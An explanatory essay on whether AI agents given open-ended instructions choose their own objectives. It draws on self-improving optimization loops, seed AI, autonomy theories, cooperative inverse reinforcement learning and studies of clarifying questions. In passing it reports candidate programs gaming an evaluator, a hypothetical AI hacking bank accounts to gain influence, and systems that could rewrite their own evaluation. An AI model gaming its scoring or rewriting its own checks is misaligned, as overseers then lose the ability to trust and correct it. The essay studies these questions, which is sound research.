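# Open-ended instructions and AI agents: who sets the objective?

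## Optimization loops, seed AI and the question of who sets the goal

An AI agent is a program that acts, for instance by running commands or editing files, to bring about some result, which is its *objective*. Some systems receive their objective as an exact score that a person has programmed in advance. Others receive an *open-ended instruction* in ordinary language, such as "improve this codebase" or "do good research", that leaves open what exactly would fulfil it. An agent given such an instruction has to decide a good deal before it can start, so it is unclear whether it is still carrying out someone else's objective or has begun to set its own.

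Who sets the objective matters most for AI systems that improve themselves. Since the 1980s, researchers have written programs that search for better code, and those programs are plainly tools. Writers on AI have also imagined a "seed AI", a system that would improve itself without human help until it matched or surpassed human intelligence. One way to distinguish the two is by who chose the objective.

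### How an optimization loop works

An *optimization loop* is a process that repeatedly proposes changes to something, scores them and keeps the better ones. It needs a starting point, a source of proposed changes, and an *evaluator*, which is the program, person or model that scores them. The evaluator's standard is the *success criterion*.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is a well-documented example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system in which large language models rewrite parts of a program in order to improve it. The user supplies a first version of the program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function *h*. This function takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers, where by convention higher is better. If the problem is to find the largest network with some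 property, *h* runs the candidate program to produce a network, checks that it has the property, and returns its size. The loop then goes like this:

1. The controlling program draws a "parent" from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt, usually with their scores, and asks a language model for a change.
3. It applies the change to the parent, which yields a new program.
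4. The evaluator runs *h* on the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop starts again.

The database supplies high scorers as parents more often, but it keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. According to a diagram in the paper, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up, likewise divides the system into a generator (the language model) and an evaluator "typically provided by the user".

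This arrangement is somewhat flexible. A user can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to program, such as the simplicity of the code, and add those grades to the scores. The language model can also suggest improvements to its own prompts. But the user switches these options on, and AlphaEvolve cannot alter *h*.

AlphaEvolve's most prominent result in 2025 was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications, so applying it recursively to the 4×4 case takes 7 × 7 = 49, and nobody had improved on that in this setting for 56 years. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google also used the system to improve its own infrastructure. A new scheduling rule recovers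 on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and a faster matrix-multiplication routine cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on, by 1%. Engineers had set the objective for that routine too, which was to minimize its running time on real chips.

The method has spread since then. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind and reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a one-year review, lists uses in chip design, DNA sequencing and power grids. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) introduced the system to business customers in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. Customers still have to supply the standard by establishing a scoring function, which Google Cloud's steps place before any optimization.

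Writing that evaluation function is hard. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They argue that users typically do not fully know how to describe their objective when they start, and work it out by running experiments and looking at the results, a process the paper calls "intentmaking". In earlier trials with in-house experts, some candidate programs had raised their scores in ways nobody wanted, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that fooled the evaluation function. So even when the score is fixed, the objective may not be settled, though in this study it was the mathematicians who revised it.

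### A loop that rewrites its own agent

AlphaEvolve improves programs that its users care about, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves at least part of itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the system after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the DGM tests each rewrite instead.

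The DGM starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model, whose weights never change, and Python code that gives the model its tools and its way of working. In each round, the DGM picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the logs of its past test runs, proposes a feature it lacks, and adds it to its own code. The DGM then tests the new version on a coding benchmark, a set of programming tasks with tests that determine whether a solution works. Any version that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one several generations later. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to become parents.

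After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which asks for changes to existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. One let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and use a second model to pick the best attempt. The changes also carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. When the researchers kept the starting agent in charge of all modifications, progress tapered off quickly, which is decent evidence that self-modification contributed to the improvement. The scores are dated because they depend on models from 2024 and early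 2025.

People chose the benchmark, and the agents had no control over it. The agents also could not change the language model or the rules for maintaining the archive and picking parents.

Later systems have moved some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to objectives. It points out that the DGM relied on a handwritten procedure for directing each agent's improvements, and it makes that procedure editable as well. The resulting system improved at grading mathematics solutions and reviewing papers as well as at coding. The tasks and evaluation protocols stayed fixed, and the paper states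 that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. It adds that a fully self-referential system should, in principle, be able to modify its own evaluation too.

### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term *seed AI*. The wiki entry *Seed AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, defines it as an artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It would probably start with very little intelligence and reach the human level or beyond after many iterations. It would have to be able to understand its own code and change it.

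The important word in the definition is "recursively". A companion Alignment Forum entry explains that an agent that merely improves itself makes linear gains, whereas one that also improves its ability to improve gains more from each step than from the last. In the simplest case, a system that gains a fixed amount *c* per round is ahead by *nc* after *n* rounds, while one that gains a fixed fraction *r* of its current ability each round has multiplied its starting ability by (1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Whether real systems would follow the second pattern is disputed. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in capability, while the economist Robin Hanson expected improvements to accumulate slowly.

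The DGM fits part of the definition of seed AI. Its agents rewrite their own code, and an agent that codes better is also better at rewriting itself. But the DGM is a specialist, and it cannot retrain the language model that limits what it can do. It could be described as a small step toward seed AI.

Another view treats this as a difference in kind, holding that a loop with a fixed objective from outside is a tool, however inventive its proposals, and that a seed AI begins where the system picks its own objectives. The record of AlphaEvolve and the DGM makes this view understandable. Designers have opened first a single program to modification, then the agent's tools, then the procedure that proposes improvements, but humans have kept control of the evaluator each time. Zhang and colleagues suggest in the conclusion of the DGM paper that a future version could let the set of tasks evolve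 alongside the agent, so that self-improvement would no longer depend on a single objective. On this view, that change would be the decisive one. However, the view fits poorly with the classical picture of seed AI, in which the system grows smarter while keeping its original goal, and "from outside" could mean several things.

### Agents that work from a written instruction

The claim also assumes that we can tell where an objective came from. This is easy with AlphaEvolve, because anyone can open the file and read *h*. It is much harder with a *language-model agent*, a program in which a language model receives a written instruction and a set of tools, then repeatedly chooses its own next action until it stops.

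The DGM's starting agent is about as simple as such agents get. Its single prompt gives the location of the code, a statement of the problem and a description of the project's tests. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, and the model chooses between them at each step. In a typical job, the model reads the instruction, looks through the files, forms a plan, which it may write out, and makes a first edit. The surrounding program shows it the result. The model might then run the tests, find that two fail, revise the edit and run them again. When it concludes that the job is done, it reports back.

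This is also a loop, but it doesn't require a score. AlphaEvolve's evaluator grades every candidate automatically. A language-model agent chooses whether to check its work, and it also decides when to stop unless the *operator* (whoever gives the agent its instructions) has set a firmer stopping condition.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, observed that a model "using tools in a loop" can brute-force many problems, and that the skill now lies in picking the right problems, setting up the tools and defining the success criteria. *Loop engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advises users to give the agent a way to verify its own work and to write down what counts as good work for their team. It also recommends a second agent as reviewer, because the main agent's reasoning will not have influenced it. Much of this advice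 returns the choice of success criterion to the operator.

### "Improve this codebase"

Suppose an operator gives a language-model agent access to a codebase, meaning all of a program's source code and tests, and types only "improve this codebase".

It helps to look first at an agent with a narrower job, which is to make one function run faster while it goes on passing a fixed set of tests. One can write this objective as a formula. Let *f* be the original function, *g* a replacement, *T*(*g*) the replacement's running time and *X* the set of test inputs. The job is then to

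minimize *T*(*g*), subject to *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a task of nearly this form. They asked it to cut the execution time of FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of the central computation in language models, and compared every modified version with the original on random inputs. The routine became 32% faster. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which the random tests could not establish. AlphaEvolve had to find a way to make the code faster, but it was not free to change the formula the code computes.

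The agent with the open-ended instruction has no formula, so it must make three decisions. First, it must decide what the words mean. "Improve" could mean fewer bugs, more speed, clearer code or lower running costs, and an operator who is about to hand the software to a new team probably wants something different from one whose servers are overloaded. Second, it must choose its *subgoals*, the intermediate aims it adopts, such as splitting up a very large file, deleting unused code or replacing an outdated library. Some of these conflict, and there will not be time for all of them. Third, it must decide what counts as success, or it has no reason to stop at one point rather than another. It cannot look up the answer. A commenter on Hacker News (2025), a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that there is no consensus on what makes a codebase good, and that 200 people doing the same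 exercise would produce 200 different results.

The decisions are also hard to separate. Suppose the agent takes "improve" to mean "make more reliable", chooses better testing as the method, writes 400 new tests, and stops when they all pass. It has interpreted the aim, chosen the method and written the evaluator it used to judge its own work a success. No single step looks strange, and a conscientious new employee might well have done the same.

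If the codebase is the agent's own, the result is much like the DGM, except that the instruction "improve this codebase" replaces the benchmark. One can argue that the objective still comes from outside, because a person wrote the instruction and the agent is trying to follow it. One can also argue that the instruction specifies so little that the agent chooses its own objective. If it does specify that little, then the claim about seed AI implies that whether the agent is a tool or something else depends on how the prompt is worded.

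## What makes an objective external or self-chosen

Two people could watch the same agent work on "improve this codebase", agree about everything it did, and still disagree about whether it chose its own objective. One of them might be thinking about who came up with the aim, while the other is thinking about who can call it off. The words "external" and "self-chosen" each have at least four meanings, and an objective can be external in one of them and self-chosen in another:

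- *Origin* is about who first produced the content of the objective. An objective is external in origin if someone other than the agent came up with it, and self-chosen in origin if the agent did.
- *Authority* is about who can revise or revoke the objective. It is external in authority if someone else can change or cancel it and the agent is then bound to go along. It is self-chosen in authority if only the agent can do this.
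- *Standard* is about whose judgment would show that the agent had the objective wrong. It is external in standard if the agent could be fully satisfied with its work and still be mistaken, because someone else's judgment overrides its own. It is self-chosen in standard if nobody else's judgment does.
- *Purpose* is about for whose sake the agent pursues the objective. It is external in purpose if the agent pursues it for someone else's benefit or because someone else wants it, and self-chosen in purpose if the agent has only its own ends in view.

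The agent that took "improve" to mean "make more reliable" and wrote 400 tests supplied part of its own objective, because its operator never mentioned reliability. But the operator can tell it to drop the tests and work on speed. The operator can also point out that the software was already reliable, in which case the agent got the job wrong even though every test passes. And the agent did the work for the operator. The objective is therefore partly self-chosen in origin, but external in authority, standard and purpose. AlphaEvolve looks like such a clear case of a tool because its objective is external in all four senses. The user writes the evaluation function *h*, can rewrite it, decides whether it captures what was wanted, and gets the benefit.

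### Having goals of one's own

Researchers tried to define autonomy for software agents long before language models, and two accounts from the mid-1990s tie it to having or generating one's own goals. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation, so an agent is always autonomous *from* something, such as its environment or another agent. He separated executive autonomy, roughly freedom in how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. In his lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) described motivational autonomy, or "goal-autonomy", as the complete form of autonomy.

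An agent can have its own goals in this sense without inventing them, because it can adopt someone else's. Castelfranchi's slides define adoption like this:

Goal-adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*))).

Here Goal(*y*, *p*) means that *y* has the goal *p*, and Bel(*x*, ...) means that *x* believes this. R-Goal means that *x* holds the goal *p* relative to that belief, so *x* keeps it only while *x* thinks *y* still has it. An agent may adopt a goal out of altruism, for its own advantage, or because both parties need the same result. Castelfranchi uses Adam Smith's example of the baker, who provides our dinner out of regard for his own interest. The baker's objective of getting bread to his customers is external in origin because they want the bread, but he adopts it for his own reason. For Castelfranchi, this kind of self-interested adoption helps an agent keep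 control over its goals.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, give a stricter definition. They use a formal specification language called Z to sort everything into three nested classes:

1. An *object* has features and is capable of some actions.
2. An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, where a goal is a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment. The goal can be someone else's, so even a coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee.
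3. An *autonomous agent* is an agent that also has motivations, meaning desires or preferences that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

Luck and d'Inverno use greed as an example of a motivation. It can give an agent a reason to form the goal of robbing a bank, though greed itself doesn't describe any state of the world. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain of adoption would never start, so they conclude that some agents must generate their own goals from motivations.

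They then describe a factory robot motivated by achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates the goal of attaching tyres. When its battery runs low, it replaces this with the goal of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it generates the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno count this robot as autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

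This result is surprising because engineers built all three motivations into the robot and the factory gets the cars. The robot produces its own goals from moment to moment, but they serve the factory's purposes, and the factory would decide whether it had fitted the tyres properly. A definition based only on where goals come from doesn't account for any of this.

Luck and d'Inverno also disagree with Castelfranchi about whether autonomy depends on context. They hold that an agent either has autonomy or doesn't. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe defend this position in *Autonomy* by separating autonomy from independence. They argue that an agent that needs help to achieve a goal can still generate goals. They contrast their view with "adjustable autonomy", where an employer gives an employee more freedom as trust grows, but grant that such degrees of independence are useful when designing real systems.

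The 1995 definition is also very permissive for language-model agents. A trained preference for tidy code can lead a coding agent to form the goal of splitting up a large file. That preference would seem to be a motivation, which would make the agent autonomous. Nearly every agent that picks its own subgoals would then qualify, including agents that stop as soon as their operator tells them to.

### Holding a mandate

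A recent theory makes authority decisive instead. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies agents by whether anyone holds a *mandate* over them. A mandate is a record of what an agent may do on behalf of a *principal*, the party for whom it acts and to whom it answers. The principal must have created the record by an act of authorization and must be able to revoke it. If *J*<sub>*t*</sub> is the mandate in force at time *t*, then:

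- an agent is *autonomous* when *J*<sub>*t*</sub> = ∅, meaning that no mandate is in force and no principal retains authority over its behavior;
- an agent is *delegated* when *J*<sub>*t*</sub> ≠ ∅, meaning that a principal has given it a limited capacity to perceive, decide and act, while keeping the authority that the mandate records.

Under these definitions, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, no matter how well it drives by itself. An open-ended instruction doesn't make an agent autonomous either. According to Ferreira, "handle this" is a genuine instruction even though it leaves the agent free to choose what to do, because the agent now owes its principal some behavior. An instruction's source matters more than its wording. If an agent receives a phishing email with instructions to transfer money, it should treat the email as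 evidence of a likely scam, because the sender has no authority over the agent.

An agent can start a task that nobody gave it and remain delegated. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that hears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday. Without being told to, the assistant notices that Friday is full, sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline, but it leaves the sending to the user. These aims are self-chosen in origin, but the user keeps authority over all of them.

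The opposite combination is a goal that someone else wrote but no longer has any authority over. Suppose a programmer builds an agent to preserve old software in a public archive and permanently gives up any right to change that objective. On Ferreira's account this agent is autonomous, because an autonomous agent's goal can have any origin and "transfer without retained authority dissolves delegation". Yet the agent didn't choose its objective in any ordinary sense, and it may be pursuing it for the public's sake. If nobody, including the agent, can revise the objective, it would be neither external nor self-chosen in terms of who has authority over it. The classical seed AI, which keeps its original goal as it grows smarter, could be in the same position.

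Suppose a hosting company owns the archive agent and can switch it off. Ferreira calls this power *ownership* and distinguishes it from the mandate. Revoking a mandate ends an agent's authority to act for someone, while shutting the agent down ends its operation. Different parties can hold the two powers, as when a vendor runs an agent that works for a customer. The hosting company is responsible for the archive agent, but the agent is still autonomous because the company has no mandate and cannot tell it to archive films instead.

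In practice, the power to shut an agent down can work much like a mandate. If the company threatens to switch the agent off unless it archives films, the agent has a reason to comply. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog summary of work by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, describes this general kind of influence, in which one agent leads another to adopt a goal that isn't in the other's interest. We can use Ferreira's distinction to determine who is entitled to direct the agent, which matters for responsibility, but not to predict whose wishes the agent will follow.

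Ferreira also uses the mandate to define when a delegated agent has gone wrong. In simplified notation, the *agency loss* is

*L* = *V*<sub>*J*</sub>(*b*<sub>*J*</sub>) − *V*<sub>*J*</sub>(*b*<sub>*A*</sub>),

where *V*<sub>*J*</sub> scores actions by how well they serve the mandate, *b*<sub>*J*</sub> is the best action the mandate allows, and *b*<sub>*A*</sub> is the allowed action that the agent took. An evaluator scores both actions on the best available information, so the agent's own mistaken beliefs don't excuse it. With "improve this codebase", the written mandate says too little to determine *V*<sub>*J*</sub>. Ferreira's answer for agents in operation is to rely on the record together with the principal's corrections. The principal's judgment then supplies part of the standard, sometimes after the work is done.

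The theory includes no experiments and classifies objectives by definition. It works well for identifying who is responsible for an agent, but poorly for identifying who thought of the agent's goals.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a homeowner hires a garden designer and tells her to do whatever she thinks best. The designer comes up with nearly all of the design, including a pond. The homeowner can still cancel the pond or end the contract, and the garden is for his enjoyment, although the designer also wants her fee. The standard for success depends on what he meant by the instruction. It could mean "use your expertise to make a garden I will like", in which case a garden he hates is a failure, or "make the garden you would be proudest of", in which case her judgment settles the matter.

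An employee who takes on her firm's aims is harder to classify. Imagine an engineer who joins a solar-panel company for the salary and comes to care about cheap solar power. The company gave her this aim and can change her duties, but it cannot change what she cares about. Castelfranchi's definition of adoption suggests asking what she would do if the company switched to selling gas boilers. If she had only adopted the company's goal, she would drop it when the company did. If she would instead resign and look for another solar company, the goal has become her own in authority and purpose, though its origin is still external.

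The remaining case is an agent whose instructions tell it to set its own tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built one from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They added a step before the usual loop of an ordinary language-model agent, in which the agent writes itself a task after reading the user's input. If the user gave a task, the agent may refine, modify or replace it. Otherwise, it proposes one. The agent can list, read and write files, and it keeps a long-term memory file that carries over between runs. The system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, encourages it to be curious.

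The agent was good at following concrete instructions. It could read a task from one file and write the answer to another, and it found the file containing its own prompt template. It often failed at deliberately ambiguous tasks because it gave up too early or didn't explore enough. When it read its own source code, it did not seem to recognize it as its own.

When the agent chose its own tasks, it solved them very well, but the tasks were unimpressive. Over many runs it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for checking square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and then proposed the same one again. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading them.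 When users asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted in the next run, but it never stored their feedback, so the effect soon wore off.

These qualitative observations of one small model from 2025 are weak evidence about what larger models would choose. The more lasting point is that, although the agent produced each task, the researchers told it to produce tasks and could change the prompt or steer it with feedback. Nachkov and colleagues themselves write that there is "no absolute open-endedness", because even a vague system prompt constrains the goals an agent sets. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, likewise describe current agentic systems as dependent on outside instructions. Some of that dependence is a design choice, since adding a single step was enough to get this agent to write its own tasks.

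The table sets these cases beside the earlier ones. Each cell names the party that fills the role.

| Case | Origin | Authority | Standard | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | User | User | User | User |
| Agent with the instruction "improve this codebase" | Operator for "improve", agent for the details | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Tyre-fitting robot | Robot, from motivations its engineers built in | Factory | Factory | Factory |
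| Garden designer with a free hand | Mostly the designer | Homeowner | Homeowner or designer, depending on the agreement | Homeowner, plus the designer's fee |
| Engineer who comes to care about solar power | Company | Company over her duties, engineer over her own aim | Company for her duties, engineer for her own aim | Both |
| Task-generating agent | Agent for each task, researchers for the instruction to set tasks | Researchers and users | Agent, unless a user gives feedback | Researchers |
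| Archive agent after a full transfer | Programmer | No other party | Unclear once the programmer has withdrawn | The public |

The archive agent's standard is unclear because the programmer's original meaning might still count, even though the programmer can no longer enforce it. In the other rows where an AI produces some of the content, people keep authority, and the agents are self-directed in a real but limited way.

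### Whom people hold responsible

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about a fictional incident in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the first study, 50 participants read that a user had told the AI to generate money and that the AI had chosen to do so by hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2) and more to blame (78.4 against 45).

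The second study varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. In the low-agency version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. The medium version repeated the first study's story. In the high-agency version, the AI decided after talking with the user that money would increase its influence in society, and then chose to hack. Each participant read one version and rated both the user and the AI.

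| Version | Who set the goal | Who chose the means | Causality: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Foreseeability: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | User | User | 62.2 / 82.0 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 51.9 / 81.0 |
| Medium agency | User | AI | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 68.9 / 42.3 |
| High agency | AI | AI | 78.1 / 48.0 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 69.3 / 41.3 |

All of the differences between the AI and the user in this table are statistically significant. Letting the AI choose the means raised its causality rating by about 17 points and lowered the user's by about 31. Letting it choose the goal as well changed both ratings by less than 3 points, and the difference between the medium and high versions was not significant. With a little over 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. (The reported group sizes also add up to 162, although the paper gives 159 recruits.)

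In the story, the user's goal of making money was innocent and the hacking was the crime, so participants may have held responsible whoever decided to break the law. The result therefore doesn't show that people care about who chose the means and not about who chose the goal. An experiment with a harmful goal and ordinary means might turn out differently.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. Their ratings depended partly on whether the agent was a human or an AI, not only on who decided what. In a further study, participants rated the AI's developer as highly causal, which lowered the user's rating but not the AI's.

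These findings cover how English-speaking participants in the UK and the US judged causality and blame for one kind of harm. They may help predict how a jury would react to an AI that picks its own methods, but they cannot establish whose objective the AI was pursuing, because someone can cause harm while working entirely toward another person's goal.

### Objectives that come from training

One objection is that no AI objective is self-chosen, because a language model's dispositions come from training that developers chose. If the model prefers reliable code to fast code, that preference came from outside, and so did every objective the model forms from it. On this view, even the task-generating agent did not originate its objectives.

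The usual reply is that people's dispositions also come from sources they didn't choose, such as evolution, upbringing and culture. If an outside cause is enough to make an objective external, then nobody has ever had a self-chosen one. Castelfranchi puts goals supplied by evolution and goals supplied by a designer in the same category, inborn or given goals. Luck and d'Inverno likewise accept built-in motivations in their autonomous robot.

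The reply is right about origin, but models and people still differ in two ways. First, developers select a model's dispositions deliberately, whereas evolution shaped people without a plan. Parents and teachers do shape children on purpose, but with much less control. Second, developers can retrain a model later if they dislike what it does. That ongoing power is a matter of authority rather than origin, so it can make an AI's objectives external even if the AI came up with them.

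Whether an objective is external or self-chosen depends partly on how specific the training was. If a developer trains a model to add tests to every codebase it touches, that objective came from the developer, even if it looks spontaneous to the operator. If the training only encourages good engineering, and the agent decides after reading the code that this project needs tests, the agent produced the objective. Many cases will fall in between, such as the task-generating agent's calculators. Its training data made calculators a likely choice, but probably nobody had decided that it should build one.

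## Interpretation as finding out what the instructor wants

There is a good argument that an agent deciding what "improve this codebase" means is only trying to find out what someone else wants, even though it may seem to be choosing its own objective.

Suppose a manager asks her assistant to book a table at "the usual place". The assistant may have to look through old receipts to work out which restaurant she means, but she has a particular one in mind, so he isn't choosing where she eats. If he books a different one, he has made a mistake, even if the food there is better.

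According to this argument, open-ended instructions work the same way. The instructor wants something fairly definite, the words are evidence of what it is, and the agent can be wrong about it. The agent may have to supply nearly all the detail, but the objective is still judged by an external standard, because the instructor's judgment overrides the agent's.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from software. A checkout page keeps timing out, and the user tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will therefore charge customers twice. The user never mentioned double charges, but it would be odd to say that an agent that prevents them has set its own objective.

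### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL). The model is a game, of a kind now often called an assistance game, between a human and a robot who both receive the same reward. That reward depends on what the human wants, and only the human knows what that is. In the notation of *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a later paper on the same model, the game consists of

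⟨*S*, {*A*<sub>H</sub>, *A*<sub>R</sub>}, *T*, {Θ, *r*}, *P*<sub>0</sub>, *γ*⟩, where:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *s* is one of them.
- *A*<sub>H</sub> and *A*<sub>R</sub> are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are single actions.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>) is the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the two players take those actions.
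- Θ is the set of objectives the human might have, and *θ* is the one she actually has. It never changes during the game, and only the human observes it.
- *r*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*) is the reward that both players receive at each step.
- *P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of each combination of starting state and *θ*. Both players know it.
- *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

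At each step the players see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's actions. The robot begins with the beliefs about *θ* that *P*<sub>0</sub> gives it and updates them as the human acts. Typing an instruction *u* is one such action, and by Bayes' rule

*P*(*θ* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*u* | *θ*) *P*(*θ*).

A reading of the instruction is probable if it was already probable before the instruction was given and someone who wanted that would have been likely to use those words. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and the robot can play optimally with strategies that depend only on the current state, the robot's belief about *θ*, and, in the human's case, what the human privately knows.

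The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, and it learns what that involves. If it watches people in the morning, it will learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't start to want coffee itself.

In the paper's example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, and at first the robot considers every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot knows she would do this whenever *θ* is below 1/3. It concludes that *θ* lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Since it will learn nothing more before acting, its best policy is to act as if *θ* equaled that average. It expects 90 staples to be worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 and 50 of each to be worth 50, so it makes 90 staples.

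The human has a reason to be informative. If *θ* is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make the mixed batch, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up a little value so that the robot doesn't misunderstand what she wants. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally. The method still requires the human to know *θ*.

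### When to guess and when to ask

Suppose an agent is told to "improve this codebase". It thinks the operator wants more speed with probability 0.5, easier maintenance with probability 0.3 and fewer defects with probability 0.2. Work that fits what she wants is worth 10 to her, and other work is worth 2. If the agent asks her which she wants, she will answer truthfully, but the interruption reduces the value to her by 1.

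If the agent doesn't ask, it should work on speed, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, compared with 4.4 for maintenance and 3.6 for defects. If it asks, it will do the right work for certain and get 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask.

More generally, let *p* be the probability of the likeliest reading and *c* the cost of a question. Guessing yields 2 + 8*p* and asking yields 10 − *c*, so the agent should ask when

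*c* < 8(1 − *p*).

| Probability of the likeliest reading | Value of guessing | Asking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.875 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

If the operator is asleep and waiting until morning would lower the payoff by 5, the agent should start making the code faster, even though it has a 50% chance of being wrong.

Looking around can also make a question unnecessary. Suppose the agent finds a string of complaints about slow pages. It would expect to find these with probability 0.9 if the operator wants speed and 0.1 if she wants something else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants speed rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Guessing now yields 9.2, slightly more than asking. Asking is only useful, though, if the agent understands the answer. If it would still misinterpret the instruction 40% of the time after asking,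 asking yields 2 + 8 × 0.6 − 1 = 5.8, and an agent with the original beliefs would do better to guess.

In each case the agent chooses what to do, but what the operator wanted determines how much the work is worth. If the operator wanted fewer defects, making the code faster is worth 2, however confident the agent was. Interpretation in this model is a kind of prediction. More evidence won't always fix the agent's poor predictions, because the agent may have left out the true reading. An agent that never considers that the operator might want lower running costs won't reach that conclusion, however long it studies the complaints.

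### Whether agents notice and ask

*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes an instruction like "optimize system performance" as a starting point for dialogue. Several recent experiments have tested whether agents treat vague instructions that way.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o remove much of the detail from 500 reports of real software problems, taken from a checked version of SWE-bench. Agents then worked from the full report, the short report, or the short report with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full one. Requiring agents to ask questions raised performance by up to 74% over the short report alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

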